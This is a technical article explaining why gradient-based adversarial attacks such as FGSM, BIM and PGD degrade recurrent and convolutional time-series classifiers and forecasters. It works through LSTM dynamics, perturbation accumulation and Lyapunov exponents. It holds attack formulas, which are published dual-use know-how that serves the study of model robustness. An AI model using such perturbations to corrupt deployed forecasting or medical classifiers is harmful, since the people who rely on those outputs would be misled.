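# Why gradient-based attacks work against recurrent and convolutional time-series models

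## Gradient attacks, recurrent networks and convolutional networks

A time series is a sequence of measurements, usually ordered by time, such as an electrocardiogram, the hourly load on a power grid or the daily price of a share. Researchers train neural networks to classify and forecast time series. These networks share a weakness with image-recognition networks. Anyone who can compute a network's derivatives can use them to find a very small change to the input that causes a large error in the output. This change is called a perturbation, and a method that uses derivatives to find it is called a gradient-based attack.

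Researchers developed the standard gradient-based attacks for image recognition between 2014 and 2017. The attacks also work on time series with almost no changes, and they substantially degrade models' performance there. Recurrent and convolutional networks, long the usual choices for time series, handle time in quite different ways, and researchers have blamed different parts of each for the attacks' success. It is less clear which property of these models makes the attacks work, and whether other models share it.

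### Classification and forecasting

*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2019) was the first large test of such attacks on time-series classifiers. It defines a series as an ordered set of $T$ real values, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$. A classifier maps the series to a probability for each class on a fixed list. One of the paper's datasets holds spectrographs of coffee beans, which the classifier has to label as Robusta or Arabica. Training lowers a loss $L$, which measures how wrong the output is. The usual loss for classifiers is the cross-entropy, which for a single series is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class.

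A forecaster returns numbers instead of a class. Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara (2019), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, wrote the task for a single series as

$$(x_{T+1}, \dots, x_{T+H}) = F(x_1, \dots, x_T) + e,$$

where $F$ is the function that the model approximates, $H$ is the number of future steps and $e$ is the error. The stretch of past values that the model reads at one time is its window. The loss is typically the squared or absolute gap between forecast and outcome. An attack on a classifier succeeds when the label flips. A forecaster has no label to flip, so the damage there is a matter of degree.

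### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads the series one step at a time and carries a vector, the hidden state $h_t$, from each step to the next. In the simplest version the update is

$$h_t = \phi(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b).$$

The matrix $W$ weights the new input, $U$ weights the old state, $b$ is a constant vector, and $\phi$ is a squashing function such as the hyperbolic tangent, which keeps every component of the state between −1 and 1. The network uses the same $W$, $U$ and $b$ at every step. A final layer turns the last hidden state, or an average of all of them, into class probabilities or a forecast.

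Simple recurrent networks are hard to train on long series, because the training signal tends to fade or blow up on its way back through the steps. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, adds a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, and three gates. Each gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at every step:

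$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$
$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The network also computes a candidate for the new content of the cell:

$$\tilde{c}_t = \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c).$$

It then scales the candidate and the old cell state by a gate each and adds them,

$$c_t = i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1},$$

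and computes the new hidden state from the result:

$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means componentwise multiplication. The forget gate $f_t$ scales the old cell state, keeping a component unchanged at 1 and erasing it at 0. The input gate $i_t$ scales the new content, and the output gate $o_t$ scales how much of the cell state passes into the hidden state. Some versions also feed the cell state into the gates.

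The gated recurrent unit (GRU), from 2014, does a similar job with two gates and no separate cell. Its update gate $u_t$ blends the old state with a candidate,

$$h_t = (1 - u_t) \odot h_{t-1} + u_t \odot \tilde{h}_t,$$

and its reset gate controls how much of the old state enters the candidate $\tilde{h}_t$.

The feature of LSTMs and GRUs that matters most here is their additive update. Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) pointed out in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* that a simple recurrent unit replaces its content at every step, whereas an LSTM or GRU keeps the existing content and adds to it. The addition creates shortcuts that bypass many time steps, and both the training signal and an attacker's gradient can travel back along them without fading so fast.

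### Convolutional networks

A one-dimensional convolutional network has no hidden state. It slides short filters along the series and computes the same weighted sum at every position. The fully convolutional network that Wang, Yan and Oates (2016), in *Time Series Classification from Scratch with Deep Neural Networks*, proposed as a baseline stacks three blocks of the form

$$y = W \otimes x + b, \qquad s = \mathrm{BN}(y), \qquad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(s),$$

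where $\otimes$ is the sliding weighted sum, BN is batch normalisation (a rescaling that steadies training) and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The filters in the three blocks are 8, 5 and 3 steps long, and the blocks have 128, 256 and 128 of them. As the review *Deep learning for time series classification* (2018) notes, the filters move one step at a time and the network pads the ends with zeros, so the series keeps its full length throughout.

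Write $S_k(t)$ for the value of feature $k$ at time $t$ after the last block. Global average pooling averages each feature over all time steps, and the score of class $c$ is a weighted sum of the averages:

$$z_c = \sum_k w_{c,k} \, \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} S_k(t).$$

Finally, a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Each $S_k(t)$ depends on at most 14 neighbouring input values (8 + 5 + 3 − 2), so only the averaging combines information from distant parts of the series. Wang and colleagues also tried a deeper related network, the residual network (ResNet), which adds each block's input back to its output. The version that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues attacked had nine convolutional layers, so by the same arithmetic each of its final features depends on about 40 time steps.

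### The input gradient and unrolling

Training needs the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights, so that it can shift the weights and bring the loss down. An attacker holds the weights fixed and differentiates with respect to the input instead. The result is the input gradient, one number for each value of the series:

$$g_t = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t}.$$

A small increase in $x_t$ raises the loss if $g_t$ is positive, and a small decrease raises it if $g_t$ is negative. The size of $g_t$ is the rate at which the loss changes with $x_t$. Backpropagation, which applies the chain rule layer by layer from the output backwards, gives these values with no more computation than the derivatives used for training.

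The chain rule applies directly to a convolutional network because information flows one way, from input to output. A recurrent network contains a loop, so one must unroll it before applying the chain rule. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) describes unrolling as making a copy of the model for each time step and passing the hidden state from copy to copy. A network that reads 100 values becomes an ordinary network 100 layers deep whose layers all share the same weights. Backpropagation through this unrolled network gives both the training gradients and the input gradient.

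Unrolling also shows what the input gradient consists of. Let $J_i = \partial h_i / \partial h_{i-1}$ be the state Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of one hidden state with respect to the previous one. If the output depends only on the last hidden state, the chain rule gives

$$g_t = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_T} \; J_T \, J_{T-1} \cdots J_{t+1} \; \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}.$$

For the simple network, $J_i = \mathrm{diag}(\phi'(a_i))\,U$, where $a_i$ is the quantity inside the squashing function at step $i$. For an LSTM, the state is the hidden state and the cell state combined into a single vector. The first input value affects the output through a product of $T-1$ state Jacobians, while the last passes through none. Pascanu and colleagues studied this product because it governs whether training signals vanish or explode. It also governs how strongly an early input value can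 move the output, and much of the dispute over recurrent networks is about how the product behaves in trained models.

### FGSM, BIM and PGD

Without a limit on changes to the input, an attacker could replace the whole series. The usual limit is a budget $\epsilon$, the largest change allowed at any one time step. The attacker looks for the perturbation within this budget that raises the loss most.

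The oldest of the standard methods is also the shortest. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the input gradient once and moves every value by the full budget in the direction of its gradient's sign:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y)).$$

Here $y$ is the correct target and $\nabla_x L$ is the vector of all the $g_t$. The attack ignores the size of each $g_t$, so it moves the input as far at time steps that barely affect the loss as at those that affect it strongly.

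The basic iterative method (BIM), from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{(0)} = x, \qquad x^{(n+1)} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{ x^{(n)} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{(n)}, y)) \big\}.$$

The clipping keeps each value within $\epsilon$ of the original. The version for images also keeps every pixel between 0 and 255. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues dropped this second limit when they adapted the method to time series, because a time series usually has no natural range.

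Projected gradient descent (PGD) became the standard many-step attack after Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put it at the centre of their work on robust training. It usually begins at a random point within the budget:

$$x^{(0)} = x + u, \quad u_t \sim U(-\epsilon, \epsilon), \qquad x^{(n+1)} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big( x^{(n)} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{(n)}, y)) \big).$$

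The operator $\Pi_\epsilon$ returns the nearest point within the budget. *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) lists this projection, along with the random start, as a difference from BIM. With a separate limit at each time step, however, projection produces the same point as clipping, so the two attacks differ only in the random start.

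Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, and called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. Their evidence came from image classifiers, and the loss of an unrolled LSTM may not be as well-behaved. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recounts that later work showed that the one-step attack underestimates a model's worst-case vulnerability.

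All three formulas assume a white-box attack, in which the attacker has access to the model's weights. A black-box attacker lacks this access and often relies on transfer, in which a perturbation computed on one model also works against another. The attacker might send inputs to the target, record the labels it returns, train a substitute model on this data, and use the substitute's gradients to compute perturbations that are then used against the target. Transfer is also a useful check on white-box results, because a model can appear robust only through gradient masking, in which gradients vanish or point in unhelpful directions even though damaging perturbations exist.

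### The first-order rule

How much can a perturbation within the budget raise the loss? For small changes $\delta_t$ the loss is close to a straight-line approximation:

$$L(x + \delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t \, \delta_t.$$

Each term in the sum depends on its own $\delta_t$ only, so the attacker can maximise them one by one. With $|\delta_t| \le \epsilon$, the best choice is $\delta_t = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(g_t)$, which contributes $\epsilon |g_t|$. Adding up,

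$$\text{largest rise in loss} \approx \epsilon \sum_{t=1}^{T} |g_t|.$$

FGSM comes from an argument Goodfellow and colleagues made about linear models. In a model with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, changing each input by at most $\epsilon$ can shift the output by up to $\epsilon m n$, so many changes too small to matter individually add up to a large one. The FGSM perturbation produces this maximum shift.

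Random noise of the same size behaves very differently. Suppose that a coin toss at each time step decides between $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$. Some tosses raise the loss and others lower it, and to first order the average effect is zero. The typical effect, in the sense of one standard deviation, is

$$\epsilon \sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t^2}.$$

For a series of 100 values with $|g_t| = 0.05$ at every step and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the attack raises the loss by 0.1 × 0.05 × 100 = 0.5. Noise typically shifts the loss by 0.1 × 0.05 × $\sqrt{100}$ = 0.05, up or down. If the loss is cross-entropy and the model gave the correct class a probability of 0.60, the attack lowers that probability to about 0.36, which is enough to flip a two-class prediction. Noise that raises the loss by 0.05 lowers it to about 0.57.

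The tenfold gap here is the square root of 100, the largest gap possible for a series of this length. It occurs when every time step matters equally. If a single time step carried the whole gradient, random noise would do as well as the attack whenever its sign at that step was correct. The attack's advantage over noise therefore depends on how widely the input gradient is spread over the series.

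Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on random noise did little to protect a network against adversarial images. One of their networks for recognising handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of one-step adversarial images. When they trained such a network on images with random noise of the same maximum size as the adversarial perturbations, the error on adversarial images was 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise. Adversarial training, which uses adversarial images with their correct labels, reduced the error to 17.9%.

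The rule can fail because it assumes that the gradient at the original series still holds at the perturbed one. Goodfellow and colleagues thought this reasonable for most networks of the time, and named LSTMs among the designs that are deliberately near-linear to make them easy to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption directly. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so the linear pieces along a line from an input can be counted. The paper found significantly more pieces in the FGSM direction than in random directions, and took this as a refutation of the linear explanation. That seems a little strong, because the count does not measure how much the slope changes between pieces, and a function with many pieces of similar slope is still nearly linear. But the finding is a good reason to treat $\epsilon \sum |g_t|$ as a first estimate. Many-step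 attacks recompute the gradient as they go because it can change along the way.

### What a budget of 0.1 means

The value of $\epsilon$ has to be interpreted relative to the scale of the data. Most experiments on time-series classification use the UCR archive, a public collection of labelled datasets. According to *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), the archive's older series are z-normalised, so each has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. On such a series, $\epsilon = 0.1$, the value that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues used, lets the attacker move each point by up to a tenth of a standard deviation. For hourly temperatures with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, this is half a degree in either direction at every hour. A perturbation that changes every point by the maximum amount has one hundredth of the variance of the series.

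Ismail Fawaz and colleagues chose a budget of 0.1 "heuristically", following work on images, where the same number gave the attacker a different amount of room relative to the spread of the data. Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.1 on small colour photographs whose values had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so their attacker could move each value by a fifth of a standard deviation.

Not every series in the archive has unit variance. *On the Use of Relative Validity Indices for Comparing Clustering Approaches* (2024) reports that the first 85 datasets were z-normalised but some of the 43 added later were not. *Statistical comparisons of time-series feature sets on classification tasks* (2026) reports that contributors normalised a few datasets incorrectly. In one heartbeat dataset, the sum of squares of each series is enough to classify the data perfectly, although it should carry no information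 after normalisation. An experiment that applies $\epsilon = 0.1$ to the whole archive without rescaling may therefore attack some datasets much harder than others.

### An LSTM under attack in 2016

Gradient attacks on recurrent networks began with text. In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) trained an LSTM to judge whether a film review was positive or negative. The network turned each word into a vector of 128 numbers, passed the vectors through an LSTM layer, averaged the layer's outputs over all the words and classified the review from that average. Papernot and colleagues unrolled the network's loop, which had looked like an obstacle to gradient methods, and computed how the classification output changed with each coordinate of each word's vector.

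They could not apply FGSM directly, because a slightly changed word vector no longer corresponds to any word. Instead, they went through each review word by word, searching a 10,000-word dictionary for the replacement that lay closest to the direction the derivatives indicated, and stopped when the model's classification flipped. In one negative review, replacing the opening "I" with "Excellent" was enough. They changed an average of 9.18 words in reviews averaging 71.06 words, about one word in eight, and flipped the classification of every review.

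The 100% figure comes from attacks on the 2,000 reviews used to train the network, all of which it had classified correctly. Its accuracy on new reviews was 78.21%, and there is no figure for attacks on those. Changing one word in eight is also not a small perturbation in the sense of a budget, since a reader would notice "Excellent" at once. Numerical series are easier to attack because their values are continuous and no dictionary restricts the attacker. Papernot and colleagues observed that FGSM applies directly to any recurrent network with continuous inputs and a differentiable loss.

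They did test one numerical case, in which a small recurrent network learned to map 10-step sequences to other 10-step sequences. Each output depended strongly on the input one or two steps earlier. By changing one input value at step 4 and another at step 6, they altered the targeted outputs at steps 5 and 8. The derivatives evidently reflected the lags built into the data. But this was a single illustration on synthetic data, and they gave no error rates.

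Neither experiment gives much evidence about why the attack worked. The review classifier was recurrent, but it also averaged over time, so every word could affect the output through a short path that bypassed most of the state updates. It was also not compared with a non-recurrent model. The experiments showed that recurrence did not prevent the attack, which was a sufficient result in 2016.

### What needs explaining

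The first-order rule makes the rival explanations easier to compare, because each must concern either the sum $\sum |g_t|$ or the attacker's ability to compute it. The sum can be large because its terms are large, as would be expected if repeated state updates amplify disturbances or if convolution and pooling make the output too sensitive. It can also be large because there are many terms of ordinary size, in which case a long series is vulnerable whatever network processes it. Other researchers find that recurrence makes gradient attacks harder, either because the terms really are small or because the attacker's gradients poorly indicate how much damage is possible.

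Gradient attacks can succeed against models that lack the memory, filters and pooling found in recurrent and convolutional networks. Logistic regression has none of these, and Goodfellow and colleagues showed that FGSM finds the worst perturbation against it exactly. With $\epsilon = 0.25$, the method raised the error of such a model from 1.6% to 99% at telling handwritten threes from sevens. An explanation specific to recurrent and convolutional networks therefore has to account for something further, such as greater damage than in other models on the same series with the same perturbation budget.

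## The case that recurrence amplifies small perturbations

A recurrent network feeds its hidden state back into the same update at every step. A perturbation that enters at step 10 of a 100-step series therefore goes through the update 90 more times before the network produces its output. If each pass enlarges it by even a few per cent, a change too small to notice can dominate the final state. Because the weights are the same at every step, the update can stretch the perturbation repeatedly in the same direction. Vorontsov, Trabelsi and colleagues (2017) noted in *On orthogonality and learning recurrent networks with long term dependencies* that this easily produces extreme amplification.

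The attacker can also add a new perturbation at every step, chosen to reinforce the effect of earlier ones on the hidden state. *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin, 2020) treats the attack as a control problem, in which the attacker computes each perturbation much as a feedback controller computes its next correction.

A network that has to recognise an early event needs a final state that depends on early inputs, and an attacker can exploit that dependence. Pascanu and colleagues pointed out that a larger derivative of a late state with respect to an early one makes the error more sensitive to all the inputs in between. They also found evidence that exploding gradients are associated with tasks that need long memory. But long memory does not always make a network sensitive to small perturbations. A nonlinear network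 can store a coarse fact, such as whether a spike occurred, and ignore small changes in the spike's height, unless it relies on the exact early values.

### From one time step to the final state

Let $\Delta h_t$ be the difference between the perturbed and the original hidden state at step $t$, and let $B_t = \partial h_t / \partial x_t$ be the immediate effect of an input value on the state. For small perturbations $\delta_t$,

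$$\Delta h_t = J_t \, \Delta h_{t-1} + B_t \, \delta_t.$$

The state Jacobian $J_t$ carries the old difference forward, and the second term adds a new one. Both runs start from the same state, so $\Delta h_0 = 0$, and repeated substitution gives

$$\Delta h_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} J_T \, J_{T-1} \cdots J_{t+1} \, B_t \, \delta_t.$$

Suppose that no $J_t$ stretches any vector by more than a factor $r$, and that no $B_t$ does so by more than $b$. The final difference then cannot exceed

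$$\epsilon \, b \, (1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{T-1}) = \epsilon \, b \, \frac{1 - r^T}{1 - r},$$

or $\epsilon b T$ when $r = 1$.

This sum can become large through growth or accumulation. With growth, $r$ is above 1 and each disturbance gets larger as it travels, so the earliest inputs can have the largest effect. With accumulation, each disturbance shrinks or keeps its size, but new ones arrive faster than old ones fade. For $r$ below 1, the total never exceeds $\epsilon b/(1-r)$, which is 10 times the effect of a single step at $r = 0.9$ and 100 times at $r = 0.99$. Writers tend to call both amplification, although only growth makes individual disturbances larger.

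### One hidden unit over 50 steps

The simplest recurrent model has one unit and no squashing function:

$$h_t = w \, h_{t-1} + x_t.$$

In the scalar linear recurrence $h_t = w h_{t-1} + x_t$, a perturbation $\delta_t$ to the input at step $t$ shifts the final state by $w^{T-t}\delta_t$. If each perturbation over 50 steps is limited to $\epsilon = 0.1$ in size, the largest possible shift is $0.1\sum_{k=0}^{49} |w|^k$. If every perturbation has size 0.1 and an independent random sign, the root-mean-square shift is $0.1\sqrt{\sum_{k=0}^{49} w^{2k}}$.

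| $w$ | Shift from the first value alone | Worst-case shift from all 50 values | Typical shift from random signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0006 | 1.0 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.71 |
| 1.1 | 10.7 | 116 | 26 |

With $w = 0.9$, the perturbations add up but none of them grows. The first value has almost no effect on the final state, and the last ten values supply about 65% of the total change. Even so, the attacker moves the state ten times as far as any single perturbation could. With $w = 1.1$, the total change is far larger, and the first ten values supply 62% of it.

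The attack beats random signs by a factor of 4.3 at $w = 0.9$, 7.1 at $w = 1$ and 4.5 at $w = 1.1$. The factor peaks at $w = 1$, where every time step has the same influence on the result.

A model with $w = 1.1$ amplifies the series along with the perturbation, so the shift of 116 is large partly because the state itself is large. If the inputs are uncorrelated random values with unit variance, the final state typically has a size of 2.3, 7.1 and 256 in the three cases, and the worst-case shift is 43%, 71% and 45% of that, respectively. Relative to the state, the shift is therefore almost no larger with growth than with decay in this model. With a constant input of 1, the shift is exactly 10% of the state for any $w$.

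A growing perturbation is more dangerous when the state cannot grow with it. In a network with a hyperbolic tangent activation, the state stays bounded, but the gap between two nearly identical states can widen until it is as large as the states themselves. The amplification argument is therefore strongest for nonlinear networks, and stronger than the linear example suggests.

### Growth and accumulation in an LSTM

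If an LSTM's gates and its candidate $\tilde{c}_t$ stay fixed, the derivative of $c_t$ with respect to $c_{t-1}$ is $\mathrm{diag}(f_t)$. Each step multiplies a perturbation on this direct path by the forget gate, whose entries are all below 1, so the perturbation cannot grow along it.

It can certainly accumulate. A forget gate that stays at 0.95 for 50 steps lets the attacker build up

$$\frac{1 - 0.95^{50}}{1 - 0.95} \approx 18$$

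times the effect of one step. At 0.99 the figure is about 39 and still rising, since the ceiling is 100. Laurent and von Brecht (2016), in *A recurrent neural network without chaos*, derived the same factor, $(1-\Theta^k)/(1-\Theta)$ for a largest forget gate of $\Theta$, in a bound on the state of a simplified gated network. They proved that this network, when it receives no input, always settles to zero. Ruling out runaway dynamics in this way does nothing to stop inputs from adding up. In their bound the input gate multiplies the total, so a closed gate keeps a perturbation out.

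Growth in an LSTM has to come through the dependence of the gates and the candidate on the previous hidden state. With the old cell state held fixed, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial c_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} = \mathrm{diag}\big(c_{t-1} \odot f_t \odot (1-f_t)\big)U_f + \mathrm{diag}\big(\tilde{c}_t \odot i_t \odot (1-i_t)\big)U_i + \mathrm{diag}\big(i_t \odot (1-\tilde{c}_t^2)\big)U_c.$$

The output gate then passes this change on to $h_t$ and adds a similar term. If the recurrent weights are large, the total can exceed 1. The first term also scales with the cell state, so the network is more sensitive to its forget gate when the cell state is large in magnitude.

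A one-unit LSTM can amplify a small perturbation even when its forget gate is below 1. Suppose the forget gate is fixed at 0.9, the input and output gates are fixed at 0.5, the candidate is $\tanh(h_{t-1})$, and there is no input. Near zero, each step multiplies the cell state by about 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.15, because the path through the candidate adds more than the forget gate removes. Growth stops as the tanh of the cell state saturates. A cell that starts at 0.01 settles near 2.27, where each step multiplies small differences by only about 0.91, while a cell that starts at −0.01 settles near −2.27. A change of 0.02 in the starting state therefore decides which of two opposite stable states the network ends in.

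Laurent and von Brecht showed stronger amplification in a network of two LSTM units with random weights and no input. They took 100,000 copies of one starting state, moved each component by at most one ten-millionth, and ran the network for 200 steps. The copies spread over essentially the whole range of states that the network visits in the long run. The weights came from a distribution with a standard deviation of 5, so the example proves only that LSTM gates allow small perturbations to grow.

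The GRU has the same division between a safe path and a risky one. Livi (2025), in *Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked out the state Jacobian of a network with update gates and no reset gate. In the notation used here it is

$$J_t = \mathrm{diag}(1-u_t) + \mathrm{diag}(u_t)\frac{\partial \tilde{h}_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} + \mathrm{diag}(\tilde{h}_t - h_{t-1})\frac{\partial u_t}{\partial h_{t-1}}.$$

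The first term only carries the old state over and cannot amplify it. The last term comes from the gate's response to the state, and it is largest when the candidate differs sharply from the old state.

### When gradients explode or vanish

Pascanu and colleagues worked out when the product of state Jacobians vanishes and when it explodes, or grows exponentially with the number of steps. In a network without a squashing function, every $J_t$ equals the recurrent matrix $U$, so the product over $k$ steps is $U^k$. An eigenvalue of $U$ is the factor by which $U$ scales a vector without turning it. The product vanishes in the long run if every eigenvalue is below 1 in absolute value, and it can explode only if at least one is above 1 in absolute value.

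With a squashing function, $J_t$ changes from step to step, so eigenvalues alone no longer determine whether a perturbation grows. A bound comes instead from the largest singular value of $U$, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector. If the slope of $\phi$ never exceeds $\gamma$, the product of the $J_t$ must vanish when this singular value is below $1/\gamma$. That limit is 1 for the hyperbolic tangent and 4 for the logistic function. An explosion is possible only above the limit, and is not guaranteed even there, because the slopes fall towards zero as the units approach their extremes. Pascanu and colleagues stated the condition in terms of the largest eigenvalue, but their proof bounds the norm of $U$, which is its largest singular value, and Vorontsov and colleagues restated the condition in those terms.

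The difference matters for attacks on short windows. Take two linear units, where the second reads the input and passes its state to the first:

$$h^{(1)}_t = 0.9\,h^{(1)}_{t-1} + h^{(2)}_{t-1}, \qquad h^{(2)}_t = 0.9\,h^{(2)}_{t-1} + x_t.$$

Both eigenvalues are 0.9, so every disturbance eventually dies out, but the largest singular value is about 1.53. A perturbation's effect on the first unit $k$ steps later is scaled by $k \times 0.9^{k-1}$, which peaks at 3.9 around ten steps. Over 50 steps with $\epsilon = 0.1$, the attacker can shift the first unit by 9.7, nearly twice as far as the single unit with $w = 1$. Eigenvalues below 1 rule out growth in the long run, but perturbations may still grow within 50 steps.

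*Stable Recurrent Models* (Miller and Hardt, 2018) gives conditions that guarantee contraction in an LSTM, meaning that differences between two hidden states shrink after enough steps. The conditions are very strict. If the forget gates can reach 0.95, the absolute weights in each row of $U_f$ must add up to less than 0.0025, and those in each row of $U_c$ to at most 0.0125. A network can exceed these limits without amplifying such differences, so exceeding them is only weak evidence that perturbations grow.

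### Lyapunov exponents

A single number can summarise how fast small differences grow along a particular run of a network. The largest Lyapunov exponent is

$$\lambda_{\max} = \lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T} \log \lVert J_T \, J_{T-1} \cdots J_1 \rVert.$$

The largest Lyapunov exponent, $\lambda_{\max}$, is the average logarithmic growth per step in the direction that grows fastest, so over $n$ steps a small difference changes by a factor of roughly $e^{\lambda_{\max} n}$. For a one-unit linear model with recurrent weight $w$, it equals $\log |w|$, which is −0.105 for $w = 0.9$ and 0.095 for $w = 1.1$. A negative value means that nearby states converge. *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) describes values near zero as the edge of chaos, where perturbations neither grow nor decay quickly. A positive value in a network whose states stay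 bounded is the usual sign of chaos.

Multiplying hundreds of Jacobians together soon exceeds a computer's numerical precision, so the standard method tracks a set of small, perpendicular perturbations instead. At each step, it applies the state Jacobian to the perturbations, makes them perpendicular again, records the logarithm of how much each has stretched, and rescales them to unit length. The average of these logarithms for each perturbation gives one of the Lyapunov exponents.

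The exponent describes infinitely small disturbances over infinite time, whereas an attacker makes finite changes to a finite series. Engelken, Wolf and Abbott (2020), in *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks*, warned that a network in which infinitely close states converge may still be unstable to larger changes, because it can have several stable states. For example, the one-unit LSTM above has a negative exponent at both of its stable states, yet a small push near zero changes which one it reaches.

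### What training does to growth

The main objection to the amplification argument is that explosive growth should be rare in the trained models people use. The weight gradient contains the same product of state Jacobians, so a network whose disturbances grow strongly at every step also produces very large, erratic weight updates during training. A network that has learned its task should therefore have a per-step growth factor near or below 1.

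This reasoning has a gap, because practitioners can train networks despite exploding gradients. Pascanu and colleagues proposed clipping, which rescales the weight gradient whenever its length passes a threshold. Clipping limits the updates during training but does not limit how sensitive the trained network is to small perturbations. Training on short sequences also helps, because gradients have fewer steps over which to grow. Measurements are therefore needed to determine whether usable networks amplify perturbations.

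Input alone tends to make a network less chaotic. Engelken and colleagues found that varying input lowers the largest Lyapunov exponent of random networks and, if strong enough, removes their chaos, partly because it pushes units towards the flat ends of the hyperbolic tangent. Laurent and von Brecht saw a similar effect in a 228-unit LSTM trained on newspaper text. With the input set to zero, two runs that started within one ten-millionth of each other eventually diverged completely. Even runs that started far apart came together after about 70 steps when the input was real text. Classifiers and forecasters always receive an input series, so the results with input are more relevant to them.

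Miller and Hardt tested the question most directly. They trained unconstrained simple recurrent networks and LSTMs on two language tasks, a music task and a task of labelling words in travel queries. None of the eight networks met their strict definition of stability, which requires any two states to move closer together at every step, whatever the input. They then used gradient ascent to search for the pairs of hidden states that moved apart most, while feeding the language LSTMs only real text. Even these pairs moved closer together over about 80 steps in the character-level model and about 100 in the word-level model. They also found that input gradients in the language models shrank with distance, and that forcing networks to contract often reduced accuracy only slightly. Because they searched for worst cases, their results are better evidence about attacks than an average growth rate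 would be, although they altered only the hidden states and never the input.

The best-performing networks seem to operate just below the point where small perturbations begin to grow. Vogt, Shlizerman and colleagues (*On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs*, 2020) trained 60 LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace*, and the more accurate ones had a largest Lyapunov exponent closer to zero. Their calculation left out the direct path through the cell, where an LSTM holds its longest-lasting memory, so it may understate how long perturbations last. Vorontsov and colleagues trained simple recurrent networks to recognise handwritten digits from one pixel at a time, a task that requires long memory. The singular values of the recurrent matrix rose to an average of about 1.05, which would roughly offset the shrinking effect of the hyperbolic tangent. In networks that predicted characters,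 the singular values moved further from 1.

Vakilipourtakalou and Mou (2020), in *How Chaotic Are Recurrent Neural Networks?*, reported no chaos at any stage of training. They trained simple recurrent networks and LSTMs on *Anna Karenina* and ran them for thousands of steps, and every run ended in a repeating cycle of words. When they removed the input, every run settled to a single point, unlike the chaotic LSTM of Laurent and von Brecht. They reproduced chaos with particular weights from earlier work but concluded that it does not occur in realistic settings. This does not rule out the amplification an attacker needs, because a run that eventually repeats itself can still amplify a disturbance during its first hundred steps, which is long enough for an attack. Their networks also took their own most probable word as the next input, so a small disturbance that leaves that word unchanged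 is not carried forward through the input.

These results make sustained explosive growth an unlikely explanation for most successful attacks, but they are much weaker evidence against accumulation. When a network's disturbances last 70 or 80 steps, an attacker has plenty of time to add them up over a 100-step series, and pushing the exponent towards zero brings the network closer to the case $w = 1$, where every input counts equally. However, most of the measurements come from networks that process text, and numerical series could require different dynamics.

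### Where growth remains

Some usable networks amplify small perturbations. In Miller and Hardt's music task of predicting the next notes of Bach chorales, networks trained on short sequences predicted better and had a worst-case stretching factor of about 3.5 per step. With longer sequences, the factor fell to about 1.5 and the advantage disappeared. Differences can still grow when the worst-case factor is 1.5, though not necessarily by half at every step. A forecaster that reads a short window is similar to the short-sequence networks, since growth over a few steps hardly disturbs its training.

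Stability can also be confined to familiar inputs. *Complexity without chaos* (2012) trained ten randomly connected networks to follow a fixed trajectory after a particular input. Their average exponent on that trajectory was about 7.1 per second before training, enough to double a small difference every tenth of a second, and about 0.05 afterwards. For a second, untrained input, the exponent was still about 3 per second after training. It was also clearly positive once the trained period had ended. An attacker limited to small changes stays close to the original series, where such a network is most stable, but measurements on ordinary data may not apply to unusual series.

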